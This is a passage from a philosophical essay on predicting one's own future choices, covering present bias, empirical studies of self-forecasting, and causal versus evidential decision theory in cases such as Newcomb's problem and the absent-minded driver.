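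Pierre's arithmetic is correct, so a defender of expected value has to accept his conclusion or reject his figures. White concedes that the constraint would be trivial for someone who thinks all reasons come from a single value, such as total happiness, though he finds that view implausible. Anyone who holds that view has to say that Pierre should tell if the figures are right.

Anyone else can dispute Pierre's figures. He counts betrayal as the same loss whenever and however it happens, and he expects it to happen anyway. The expected loss is therefore almost the same whether he tells the secret now or keeps quiet, so his choice depends on his popularity. But the friend presumably benefits from every month that the secret lasts. If that makes a later betrayal worth −17 instead of −20, keeping quiet is worth about −16.2, and Pierre should do so. Even if the delay does the friend no good,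 selling a confidence for popularity may be worse than letting it slip, and if it is worse by more than 2, he should again keep quiet. Both corrections leave his chance of staying loyal at 0.05. His reasoning can therefore go wrong because of how he values betrayal, even if his prediction is accurate and he is entitled to use it.

The second correction has a problem. If the popularity were worth 10 instead of 3, selling the confidence would have to be worse than a lapse by more than 9, and a larger temptation would require a larger difference. A penalty that always grows enough to outweigh the temptation has the same effect as a rule against considering it. Expected value can therefore give the right answer about Pierre, but only if he has settled which benefits he may count before he assigns the values. His case is a counterexample to the view that he needs to weigh only the harms and benefits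 to the people affected, but not to using a follow-through probability. Procrastinate, who has promised nothing yet, can use hers.

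## How accurately people predict their own later choices

If Procrastinate is to use her follow-through probability, it needs to be roughly right. Economists have tested such predictions, mostly by asking people how much work or exercise they will do and then recording how much they do. On average, people overestimate how much they will do, but the size of the error varies greatly between settings.

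### Present bias and partial naivety

Most of this research uses the same model of temptation. The economists Phelps and Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next, and Laibson later applied it to a single person. If u₀ is how well off she is today, u₁ how well off she is tomorrow, and so on, she ranks her prospects today by

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

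The factor δ represents ordinary impatience at a constant rate, which by itself never makes her abandon a plan. If β is below 1, she also gives today extra weight over every later day. Economists call these preferences present-biased, or quasi-hyperbolic. On Monday, β applies equally to Thursday and Friday, so it doesn't affect how she compares them. On Thursday, it applies only to Friday, so she may put off work she had planned to do that day.

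*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) added a second number, β̂, for the β a person believes she will have in future. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β, and a naive person has β̂ = 1. A partially naive person, whose β̂ is between β and 1, knows she will be tempted but underestimates how strongly.

Suppose Procrastinate has β = 0.7, β̂ = 0.9 and δ = 1. She could send a student brief comments tonight, which would take effort worth 4 and do good worth 10 later. Or she could write a full review tomorrow, which would take effort worth 18 and do good worth 25. Brief comments would be too late by tomorrow. As she sees it tonight, the brief comments are worth −4 + 0.7 × 10 = 3, and a full review tomorrow is worth 0.7 × (25 − 18) = 4.9 if she writes it.

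Tomorrow the effort will be immediate and the benefit will still be in the future, so she will write the review only if β × 25 is more than 18. She thinks her β is 0.9, and 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, so she expects to write it and waits. But her true β is 0.7, and 0.7 × 25 = 17.5, so she doesn't write the review and the student gets nothing. She would have sent the brief comments if she had known her true β, or if the full review had never been possible.

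O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that adding an attractive option can lead a person to procrastinate. Someone who would have put her savings into the only fund on offer may invest nothing when there are several, because she keeps planning to work out soon which is best. People may also procrastinate more over important goals than over trivial ones, because they make more ambitious plans for the important ones.

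In this model, the person is certain of her mistaken belief, but the same mistake can distort a credence. Suppose the effort the full review takes depends on how tomorrow goes and is equally likely to be anything from 12.5 to 25. Procrastinate will write it if the effort is below 17.5, but expects to write it if the effort is below 22.5. Her true chance of writing it is 5/12.5 = 0.4, but her credence that she will is 10/12.5 = 0.8. If we average over the efforts at which she would write, waiting seems to her worth 4.2 but is really worth 2.8. So she waits again, although the brief comments are worth 3.

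### Predicted and actual effort

In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) paid people online to transcribe strings of characters on three consecutive days. Participants chose how much to do that day and on later days at five wages, and predicted what they would choose when the later days came. The 80 people in the main analysis chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, and predicted a difference of 10%. Estimates of β for effort ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, and estimates of β̂ from 0.80 to 0.88.

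On these averages, participants foresaw more than half of their bias. But the gap between their predictions and their choices is not statistically significant, so the sample is too small to show how much they missed. Cerrone and colleagues also estimated self-knowledge person by person, using an earlier study's method, and found that participants understood only about 26% of their bias.

Other experiments have found less self-knowledge. *Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk, 2025) estimated β at 0.82 from what participants did and at 1.03 from what they predicted, so participants foresaw none of their present bias. They were much better at judging each other, and their predictions about other participants implied a β of 0.87. In a 2016 draft, Fedyk reports the same pattern among students, who were overconfident about how early they would hand in an assignment but more accurate about their classmates.

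*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) followed 100 people for seven weeks. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implies a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.83, and they anticipated no more than 24% of this bias. They also wanted 4–12% less work when asked just after finishing some tasks than when asked the same question just before.

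Cerrone and colleagues suggest that their participants did better partly because they were predicting one day ahead rather than a week. Procrastinate has to predict at least several days ahead, so her situation is more like that of the earlier participants. But even large misjudgements of β can produce small forecasting errors. In the 2026 experiment, where people chose between 3 and 13 jobs, 87% of predictions were within two jobs of the number actually chosen.

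### Gym members

People make larger errors when predicting how often they will go to the gym. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier studied the records of 7,752 members of three clubs in New England. Members who chose a monthly contract costing at least $70 went on average 4.36 times a month in their first six months, and so paid about $17 a visit. With a ten-visit pass, they could have paid $10 a visit, and 80% of them would have saved money. In a separate survey at a shopping mall, gym users expected to go 9.50 times in the following month, while average attendance at the three clubs was 4.17. The comparison is rough, because the survey covered only 48 people, who were not members of those clubs.

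Some members might have knowingly paid extra for a flat fee because it made each further visit free, which would encourage them to go. But that would not explain why members expected to go twice as often as they did. It also probably doesn't explain why they kept paying after they stopped going. On average, more than two full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. Pressure from sales staff could explain much of this behaviour, but not the members' forecasts.

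Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, compared gym members' forecasts of their attendance with their actual attendance. They asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest how often they would go in the next four weeks if they received various payments per visit, then randomly assigned some of those payments. They estimated average values of 0.55 for β and 0.84 for β̂, which means that members were aware of a little over a third of their bias.

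### Learning from one's record

Most of these members had been going to the gym for months, so they had plenty of evidence about themselves. Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024), in *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, used answers from the same experiment to find out why they still overestimated how often they would go. Members had gone to the gym on about 23% of past days but overestimated this figure by nine percentage points, and they overestimated their future attendance by fifteen. They were also at least 19 percentage points more likely to remember a day on which they went than a day on which they didn't. The half who most overestimated their past attendance were aware of about 25% of their bias, and the other half were aware of about 50% of theirs.

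Bad memory may not fully explain their optimism. As Sial and colleagues explain, people also fill gaps in their memory with what they already believe about themselves, so someone who thinks she is diligent will assume she went on the days she has forgotten. Either way, her memory of her record will do little to correct her forecast.

People seem to learn well from a short, recent record of their own behaviour. In Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's experiment (*Learning about one's self*), participants worked on two fixed dates and, in the week before each, predicted their effort. Their first predictions were too optimistic, but they then revised them as the rules of probability require. However, they had underestimated how much they would learn from the first date, which Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann think may lead people to experiment too little. The two findings are compatible if people draw sound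 conclusions from the record they remember, and that record becomes more flattering with time. McGranaghan, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026) have registered an experiment on whether people recognise present bias in their past behaviour (*Forward and Backward Naivete in Unpleasant Tasks*).

### Whether wanting to be bound shows self-knowledge

Nora has a reason to book the taxi only if she thinks she might otherwise stay late. Economists have therefore often treated demand for commitments like this as proof that people know their own weakness. Carrera and colleagues tested this by offering gym members a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in four weeks. The second offer can never pay more than the first, so it should appeal only to someone who wants the pressure to go. Even so, 49% of members chose it.

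But about three in ten members also accepted the offer when the condition was going *fewer* than 12 times, including nearly half of those who had accepted the first. Nobody using these contracts for self-control should want both. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people misjudged what the offers were worth or felt some pressure to accept. Members who most overestimated their future attendance were more likely to accept contracts for more visits, and 35% of those who accepted such a contract missed the target.

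Willingness to pay was a better test. Someone who expects to go eight times should value a small rise in the payment per visit at about eight times the rise. If she values it more than that, she presumably wants the encouragement as well as the money. On average, members valued each extra visit that the payments would induce at $1.78 more than someone without a self-control problem would, so they had some awareness of their bias. Their choices of contract were almost unrelated to that awareness. So if Procrastinate is keen to arrange the Friday meeting, she can't take that as a sign that she has judged her weakness correctly. She needs to know whether such meetings have worked for her before.

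### What the measurements leave open

A person who does less work than she planned may have learned something, such as how tired she would be. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that revised choices alone rarely prove that her preferences are inconsistent over time, though researchers can prove it if they can put prices on the options. Optimistic forecasts could likewise come from underestimating either how busy one will be or how tempted. The difference matters to Zimmerman, who excludes predictions of one's own choices, but not to someone who goes by expected value.

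Present bias does not prove irrationality either. Carrera and colleagues judge whether commitment contracts benefit people by those people's long-run preferences, which leave out the extra weight on today, and they acknowledge that this standard is controversial. This is like judging Nora's evening by her afternoon preferences rather than the ones she has at eleven. Marušić could accept every number in these studies and still object to Procrastinate's relying on them, because the studies help estimate how likely she is to follow through but do not settle whether she may use that estimate.

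### From a record to a credence

Suppose Procrastinate feels 0.8 sure that she would write the review, but has written only four of the last ten she agreed to write. In the original case, she should agree if her probability of writing it is above 0.5. Agreeing is worth 6 at 0.8 and −2 at 0.4, so she should agree if she relies on her feeling and decline if she relies on her record.

She could take a weighted average of the two. If she gives her feeling a weight of w, her credence is 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w), which is above 0.5 only if w is above 0.25. The right weight depends on how she felt on the earlier occasions. If she felt 0.8 sure all ten times, her record already shows how often she follows through when she feels that way, so she should give the feeling no further weight. If she usually felt doubtful and is unusually confident now, her confidence is new evidence and might deserve a weight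 above 0.25. Recording how sure she feels each time she agrees to something, as well as whether she does it, would help her choose the weight.

Even ten cases are enough to discredit the 0.8, because at that rate she would write four or fewer reviews out of ten less than 1% of the time. A true rate of 0.6, which would justify agreeing, is harder to exclude, since it would produce a record this poor about 17% of the time. But she doesn't need to exclude it. If she started out thinking every rate equally likely, her credence that she would write the next review should now be (4 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.42, and she should decline.

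She should count the reviews in her files, because she will probably remember the ones she wrote better than the ones she didn't. She might also ask what she would expect of a colleague with the same record, since Fedyk's participants were much better at judging others than themselves. But she shouldn't lower her confidence by a standard fraction. Halving it would be about right for the gym users in the mall but far too much for the people transcribing characters. Some people don't need to lower their forecasts at all. Of the 77 participants whose biases Cerrone and colleagues estimated individually, 20 preferred to do more of the work immediately and correctly predicted that they would.

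### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the gym experiment, warning members that people tend to overestimate their attendance made them more pessimistic about their self-control without making their self-control worse. This is the closest evidence on whether Procrastinate would lose heart and do even worse if she accepted the lower figure. Carrera and colleagues randomly chose some members to receive information before making their forecasts. Telling members how often they had gone in the past made no meaningful difference to their beliefs, but adding the warning that members of this gym tend to overestimate their attendance did. The average β̂ was 0.78 among those who received the warning and 0.86 among those who received no information, while the estimates of β were almost identical.

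Augenblick and Rabin also varied the reward for an accurate prediction more than thirtyfold. The size of the reward changed neither participants' predictions nor their later work. If people tended to work so as to make their predictions come true, a larger reward should have made them do so more.

Even the members who received the warning remained too optimistic, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to people who expect to fail. The warning could also have reduced attendance indirectly, because it made members less willing to accept contracts for more visits. A contract for 12 visits raised attendance by about four visits, even among members who hadn't wanted it. A pessimistic forecast can therefore do harm by leading someone to refuse help that would have worked.

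If Procrastinate's credence does affect her conduct, she needs a credence that will still be accurate once she has it. Suppose her chance of writing the review is 0.2 + 0.5c, where c is her credence that she would write it. If c is 0.8, her chance is 0.6. If she lowers c to 0.6, her chance falls to 0.5, and further corrections bring both to 0.4. She then declines and gets 0. She would have been better off not examining her confidence, because she would have agreed with a 0.6 chance of success, which is worth 2. But she can't keep a credence of 0.8 once she knows that it makes her chance only 0.6. Optimism can also leave her worse off at an earlier stage, as when she passed up the brief comments.

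Two credences may also each prove accurate. Suppose her chance of writing the review is 0.7 if her credence is at least 0.5, and 0.3 otherwise. Then a credence of 0.7 or 0.3 would be correct if she held it, and her evidence doesn't favour either. Agreeing with a credence of 0.7 is worth 4, so she has a good reason to be hopeful and doesn't have to deceive herself. But if she felt 0.8 sure on all ten earlier occasions and wrote only four reviews, she has strong evidence that confidence doesn't raise her chance to 0.7.

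## Whether a present choice that is only evidence about later choices should count

Procrastinate has a credence of 0.25 that she would write the review if she agreed, but 0.4 that she will write it given that she agrees, because agreeing is a sign of a conscientious character. In the original case she should decline on either figure, since both are below the threshold of 0.5. But if declining were worth −4, the threshold would be 0.3. Agreeing would then be worth −5 on the first figure and −2 on the second, so she should decline according to causal decision theory and agree according to evidential decision theory.

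### Newcomb's problem

The dispute between the two theories began with a case that involves no later choice. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. You may take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both.

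Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Your expected payoff is $990,000 given that you take one box and $11,000 given that you take both, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change whether the $1,000,000 is already in the box. If c is your credence that it is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000c and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever c is.

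People who take one box point out that they end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists reply that the case rewards irrationality. They can also advise you to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes her prediction, even though they think taking only one is irrational when the time comes to choose.

The two theories disagree as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) suggest in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that cases with this structure are fairly common, since employers predict whether their employees will be trustworthy and parents predict what their children will do.

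### One more cigarette

A person's own later conduct can take the place of the predictor's box. Rosa wants to give up smoking. A cigarette today is worth 2 to her, and abstaining from tomorrow onwards is worth 50. Her credence that she will abstain later is 0.6 given that she abstains today and 0.5 given that she smokes. Evidential decision theory scores her options as follows:

abstain today: 0.6 × 50 = 30

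smoke today: 2 + 0.5 × 50 = 27.

So she should abstain. Causal decision theory's recommendation depends on why the two credences differ. Suppose that today's choice only reveals her character. She is either the sort of person who will manage to give up or the sort who won't, and one cigarette doesn't change which. If she thinks she is as likely to smoke today as not, her credence that she will manage to give up is 0.55. Abstaining today is then worth 27.5 and smoking 29.5. If she were surer of what she was about to do, both values would change by the same amount, so smoking would still be ahead by 2.

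Suppose instead that each day without a cigarette makes it easier to abstain the next day. Her chance of abstaining later would then be 0.6 if she abstained today and 0.5 if she smoked, and she should abstain today under both theories.

Most real cases are probably a mixture. For a causal decision theorist, abstaining today is worthwhile if it would itself raise the chance of abstaining later by more than 2/50, or 4 percentage points. On this view Rosa has to know how much of the ten-point difference is due to habit, which an evidential decision theorist doesn't need to know. Rosa can't easily work this out from her record, because it would look much the same if the whole difference came from her character.

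The argument about who ends up richer applies here too. People in Rosa's position who abstain today do better than those who smoke, averaging 30 rather than 27. A causal decision theorist will answer that if character explains the whole difference, the abstainers would have averaged 32 by smoking today, since 60% of them were going to give up anyway.

The predictor has already acted, whereas Rosa's later choices are still to come. Spohn explains in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* that this order in time is inessential to the causal argument, which needs only the premise that the act does not influence the prediction. But the timing makes this premise harder to satisfy in Rosa's case, because tomorrow she will remember what she did today, and the memory may well affect what she chooses.

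Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that evidential decision theorists should agree with causal ones about such cases. A person's character influences her choice through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what these are when she chooses. If Rosa has already taken account of how strongly she craves a cigarette and how much she wants to give up, she learns nothing more about her character from whether she smokes. Her credence that she will abstain later is therefore the same whether or not she smokes now, and both theories recommend smoking. This argument requires much self-knowledge. Gym members who could not say how often they had been going may also not know how strong their motives are, and someone unsure of her motives can still learn about them from what she does.

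Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, objects to the causal view. An observer who sees Rosa abstain will become more confident that she will abstain later, and so will Rosa once she has abstained. Under causal decision theory, she can use the figure of 0.6 tomorrow to decide, say, whether to throw out her ashtrays. She must disregard the connection only while she is choosing today. Ahmed thinks it is a mistake to give people this special perspective on acts they are still considering, and argues that it exposes them to a guaranteed loss over a series of choices.

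A causal decision theorist can reply that Rosa's position today is special because she chooses whether to smoke today's cigarette, while the observer only watches. This explains why she should consider what the cigarette would cause, but not why she should ignore what she would learn from smoking it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Choices as precedents

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks ordinary self-control depends on connections like Rosa's. On this view, a person resists temptation by treating today's choice as a precedent. If she gives in now, she can expect to give in on similar occasions. In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, he suggests that such predictions, which feed back into the behaviour they predict, play a part in much of human experience.

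The theory starts from the finding that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically. In a simple version, a reward of size A that is D days away is worth A/(1 + D) today. Suppose that once a week Rosa can choose between a reward of 4 at once and a reward of 10 two days later. The first is worth 4 to her today and the second about 3.33, so she takes the 4.

Now suppose she expects to choose in the next two weeks whatever she chooses today.

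| Week | Smaller reward, valued today | Larger reward, valued today |
|---|---|---|
| This week | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Next week | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The week after | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Total | 4.77 | 4.92 |

Rosa now prefers the larger rewards, although no single reward has changed in value. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that a good theory of self-control has to explain how people resist a temptation while giving it their full attention. Rosa can do this without distracting or binding herself in advance, because even while she looks at the smaller reward, she wants the whole series of larger ones most.

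The table assumes that today's choice is a perfect sign of the next two. If it is a weaker sign, Rosa gives up 0.67 today for a better chance of gaining 0.82 in total from the later weeks. The trade is worthwhile only if choosing the larger reward today raises the probability that she chooses it in each of those weeks by at least about 81 percentage points. If she considers a year of weekly choices, about 21 points are enough. Precedents are therefore more effective for temptations that come up often.

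Ainslie's account leaves open whether a precedent causes later choices or is only evidence about them. If Rosa gives in today, she may remember it next week, expect to fail again and see little point in holding out. In that case her choice today affects her later choices, and a causal decision theorist will count the effect. We can separate the two possibilities by imagining that she will forget her choice overnight. It then can't affect her later choices through her memory, but it is still evidence of how she chooses in such situations. If she should still hold out when she knows she will forget, then a choice that is only evidence about later choices should count.

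Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, discusses this kind of self-control in *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018). An evidential decision theorist can say that Rosa reasons well whether or not she will remember her choice. A causal decision theorist has to say that she is treating a symptom of self-control as a means to it if she will forget her choice. That criticism is hard to dismiss, but it applies to few real people, because those who treat their choices as precedents usually remember them.

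### Which acts count as evidence

If a person has several choices ahead of her, an evidential decision theorist must also decide which of them to treat as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter worked out the options for artificial agents. In their model, an agent alternates between acting and observing. A state of the world that the agent can't observe directly may influence both its actions and its observations. This hidden state might include, for example, facts about the agent's own program.

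The theories differ in the probability the agent assigns to a hidden state s before its next observation. Let h be everything that has happened so far, a the next act, and π the agent's policy for the rest of its life.

| Theory | Probability of the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Causal | P(s given h) |
| Action-evidential | P(s given h and a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(s given h and π) |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the causal theory has no separate policy version. A causal agent evaluates an act by supposing that something outside the model sets it, which cuts the link between the act and the hidden state. Setting later acts in the same way gives the agent no information about the hidden state, and later acts can't influence an earlier observation, so including them in the supposition makes no difference.

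One of their examples involves a parasite that makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. Half of all agents have it. An agent can pay a doctor 4 to remove any parasite, or skip the doctor and lose 10 if it is infected. An agent that skips the doctor will certainly meet a kitten if it is healthy, and will meet one with probability 0.2 if it is infected. Petting the kitten is worth 1. Infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time.

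The causal agent would pet the kitten, since petting doesn't cause infection. Skipping the doctor is worth −5 for the risk of illness plus 0.6 for the chance to pet a kitten, or −4.4, so the agent sees the doctor, which loses only 4.

The evidential agents would not pet the kitten, because petting it would be evidence that they are infected. The action-evidential agent assigns probability 0.4 to falling ill without meeting a kitten, and 0.6 to meeting one and leaving it alone, in which case its chance of being infected would be only 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth about −4.3 to this agent, so it also pays for the doctor. The policy-evidential agent already treats the fact that it would leave a kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy. Everitt and colleagues calculate that skipping the doctor is worth about −3.5 to this agent, so it doesn't go.

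The figure of −3.5 depends on an idle act in the model. The formula conditions on all the agent's acts agreeing with its policy. An agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten still has an idle second act, which agrees with the policy only half the time, so the cases in which it falls ill get half the weight. Without the idle act, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1 and the agent would pay. We could instead treat leaving kittens alone as a trait that 80% of healthy agents and 20% of infected ones have. An agent with the trait would then have a 20% chance of being infected, and skipping the doctor would be worth −2. This seems closer to the idea that a policy is evidence of what kind of agent one is, but it makes the advice look worse, since the agent skips a treatment it may need because of what it would do with a kitten it may never meet.

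None of these theories uses a follow-through probability. The agents assume that at each later step they will do whatever is then best, as in backward induction, and they use the probabilities of their own acts only as evidence about the hidden state. If Rosa reasoned this way, she would assume that she will abstain from tomorrow on, because that is worth 50, and under all three theories she should smoke today and expect 52. She gets the evidential verdict of 30 against 27 only if she is unsure of her later choice and treats today's choice as evidence about it.

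### Putting one's decisions into the causal picture

Spohn defended taking both boxes for more than twenty years and then changed his mind, without giving up causal decision theory. His new argument rests on a distinction between an act and the decision that leads to it. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn (2003) calls the resulting theory reflexive decision theory, because the agent includes her own present and future decisions in her causal model.

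A decision can have effects that the act itself does not. In the toxin puzzle, the billionaire pays for an intention, so deciding tonight to drink brings in the money even though drinking tomorrow doesn't. If we leave the decision out of the model, drinking seems to cause a payment that came before it, when in fact the decision causes both the payment and the drinking. On Spohn's view, a causal decision theorist should evaluate the decision by all its effects, and so should decide to drink, and then drink.

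Three stories about smoking and cancer illustrate the distinction. In the first, smoking causes cancer, so you shouldn't smoke. In the second, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Abstaining doesn't protect you, and Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that you may as well smoke. In the third, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, even if you never smoke. Spohn says that a rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. This assumes that she can get rid of a desire because it is harmful, which is more plausible for a decision than for a craving.

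Rosa's case can be treated the same way. Perhaps today's cigarette does not affect her later conduct, but a decision this morning to quit would make her abstain today and make her more likely to abstain later. If the decision would raise the later probability from 0.5 to 0.6, a causal decision theorist can recommend it, with the same scores of 30 and 27. But Rosa could also decide to smoke today and quit from tomorrow. If that decision worked with probability r, it would be worth 2 + 50r, which is more than 30 when r is above 0.56. So she should abstain today only if decisions to quit tomorrow are less effective than decisions to quit now. Her record can help her judge this if she counts both kinds of decision.

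Spohn requires each act in the model to result from exactly one decision. The agent either decides now, in which case she intends her later act, or decides later, in which case she can for now only predict it. She should decide at whichever time gives her the higher expected utility. Spohn thus presents resolute and sophisticated choice as two cases of one theory, differing only in when the agent decides.

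However, Rosa may decide today to give up smoking and still think there is a 0.4 chance that she will reconsider. Spohn grants that a person can always reconsider, but argues that if her own model includes that possibility, she hasn't yet decided. He calls the ability to stay decided "commitment power" and accepts that nobody has enough of it to resist the Sirens. Someone who doubts that she has enough to give up smoking needs to include the probability of a lapse in her model, but the rule of one decision for each act doesn't allow this.

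Spohn's treatment of Newcomb's problem has a further difficulty. The decision can influence the predictor only if it comes before the prediction, but people usually start deliberating when they see the boxes. Spohn suggests that a rational person was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He calls this suggestion perhaps the weak part of his account.

### When two choices are evidence about each other

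Spohn developed the theory to explain cooperation between people. In Spohn's dependency equilibrium, the players' acts may be correlated, and each act a player might perform has the highest expected utility given that she performs it. Suppose two people who think alike must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 5. Not cooperating is better for each whatever the other does. But if each is certain that the other will choose as she does, cooperating is worth 3 and not cooperating is worth 2, so joint cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

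According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), a typical game has only isolated standard equilibria, in which the players choose independently, but a high-dimensional set of equilibria once their choices may depend on one another. A theory of rational choice would still have to specify which correlations the players should expect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related equilibrium for artificial agents that are part of the environment they predict, and shows that a version in which the agents receive correlated signals includes Spohn's.

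We might think of Rosa today and Rosa tomorrow as two such players. But tomorrow she will remember whether she smoked today, so tomorrow's choice won't be evidence about today's. Each choice can be evidence about the other only if she can't remember.

### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver sitting in a bar, planning her trip home along a highway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and if she passes both, she spends the night in a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and when she reaches one she won't remember whether she has already passed another.

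She can't plan to leave at the second exit, because she won't know which it is. If she plans always to leave, she gets 0, and if she plans always to continue, she gets 1. But she can do better by leaving it to chance. If she continues with probability p at each exit, her expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest when p is 2/3 and is then worth 4/3.

Now suppose she has adopted this plan and reaches an exit. She always reaches the first exit but reaches the second only two thirds of the time, so it is natural for her to have credence 0.6 that she is at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein let her reconsider her probability of continuing for this exit and any that follows. A new value of p is then worth

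0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

where the second part covers the possibility that she is already at the second exit. This is highest when p is 1/3. She seems to have reason to abandon the best plan, although she has learned nothing she didn't expect and wants the same things as before.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. At one exit, they argue, the driver controls only what she does there, so she should hold her choice at the other exit fixed. Suppose she assumes that she continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If she is at the first exit and continues, she can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. Her options are then worth

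continue: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

Since the two options are equally good, she has no reason to depart from the plan. If she assumed any probability other than 2/3 for the other exit, one option would be better, so 2/3 is the only probability she could keep to on reflection.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) were not persuaded. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, they ask why the driver should think that changing her mind now is "no evidence about future behavior" when she will face identical circumstances at the next exit. Whatever leads her to leave here would presumably lead her to leave there too. The disagreement is the same as the one about Rosa, but the driver's two choices are much more closely related than Rosa's because nothing the driver is aware of distinguishes them.

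However, if the driver treats her choice at the other exit as varying with this one, she also has to reconsider which exit she is at. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second exit less often than one who continues with probability 2/3, so her credence that she is at the first exit should be 0.75 rather than 0.6. She can account for this in several ways.

| How she reasons at an exit | Probability of continuing | Value if she always does this |
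|---|---|---|
| Holds the other choice fixed | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Lets it vary, and keeps the credence of 0.6 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Lets it vary, and revises plan and credence until they fit | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Lets it vary, and works out a new credence for each plan she considers | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Lets it vary, and weights whole trips | 2/3 | 1.33 |

The last row uses what Piccione and Rubinstein call z-consistency to assign credences. The driver gives each complete trip its ordinary probability and divides that probability among the exits the trip passes. As Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern observed, her expected utility at an exit is then 4p − 3p², the same as in the bar, so the plan she made there still looks best.

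Two combinations therefore support the original plan. The driver can count each arrival at an exit separately and hold the other choice fixed, as a causal decision theorist would, or she can weight whole trips and treat her choice as evidence about the other one, as an evidential decision theorist would. She departs from the plan if she counts arrivals separately and also lets the other choice vary. The example alone doesn't favour either theory, since each supports the plan under one way of assigning credences.

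Piccione and Rubinstein think the puzzle is most serious when the driver can't randomise. Her best plan is then to continue, which is worth 1. But at an exit she has credence 0.5 that she is at the first, so leaving is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, even if she holds fixed that she would continue at the other exit. If she had planned to leave, she would know that she was at the first exit and would want to continue. So a driver who holds the other choice fixed can't keep to either plan. A driver who weights whole trips and treats her two choices as the same can keep to the plan of continuing, because she expects 1 given that she continues and 0 given that she leaves.

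Holding the other choice fixed can also keep a driver in a bad plan. Suppose she has to turn left or right at each of two junctions that look alike. Turning left both times is worth 10, turning right both times is worth 4, and anything else is worth 0. If she has planned to turn right and holds the other turn fixed, turning right is worth 4 and turning left is worth 0, so she keeps to the worse plan. If she treats this turn as evidence about the other, turning left is worth 10. Aumann and colleagues accept that she can coordinate her choices only at the planning stage. That is reasonable advice if she has had a chance to plan, but it doesn't help if she hasn't.

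### Recent work on forgetful agents

Computer scientists who study agents with imperfect memory have mostly left open whether an agent should count what its present choice indicates about its later ones. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defines the causal approach much as Aumann, Hart and Perry did. A player may change what she does now while assuming that she keeps to her strategy at every other arrival. Every imperfect-recall game has at least one strategy that a causal player would not want to change. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also uses causal decision theory, with a matching way of assigning credences, in algorithms for agents that may reach the same choice more than once without knowing it.

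Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the approach to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor works by running a simulation of you, and you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. With credence 0.5 in each possibility, taking one box is worth

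0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

more than taking both, even for a causal decision theorist. Cooper and colleagues prove that something similar works for many other cases in which parts of the world depend on the agent's policy, provided that the dependence is smooth enough. The best plan made in advance is then always among the plans that a causal decision theorist could keep to, though it may not be the only one.

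One proposal is that you should reason in this way even if the predictor simulates nobody, because anything that is sure to act as you do might as well be you. This seems unlikely to help Rosa, because she knows that it is today and not tomorrow, and her two credences differ by only ten points. A causal decision theorist who wants her to abstain has to find something she can do today, such as making a decision or starting a habit, that would change what she does later.

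## Whether choosing step by step by causal reasoning leads to certain loss

Under causal decision theory, Rosa ignores what smoking today's cigarette would reveal about her while she decides whether to smoke it, but takes it into account afterwards. Ahmed uses only two choices to show that this can lead to a guaranteed loss.

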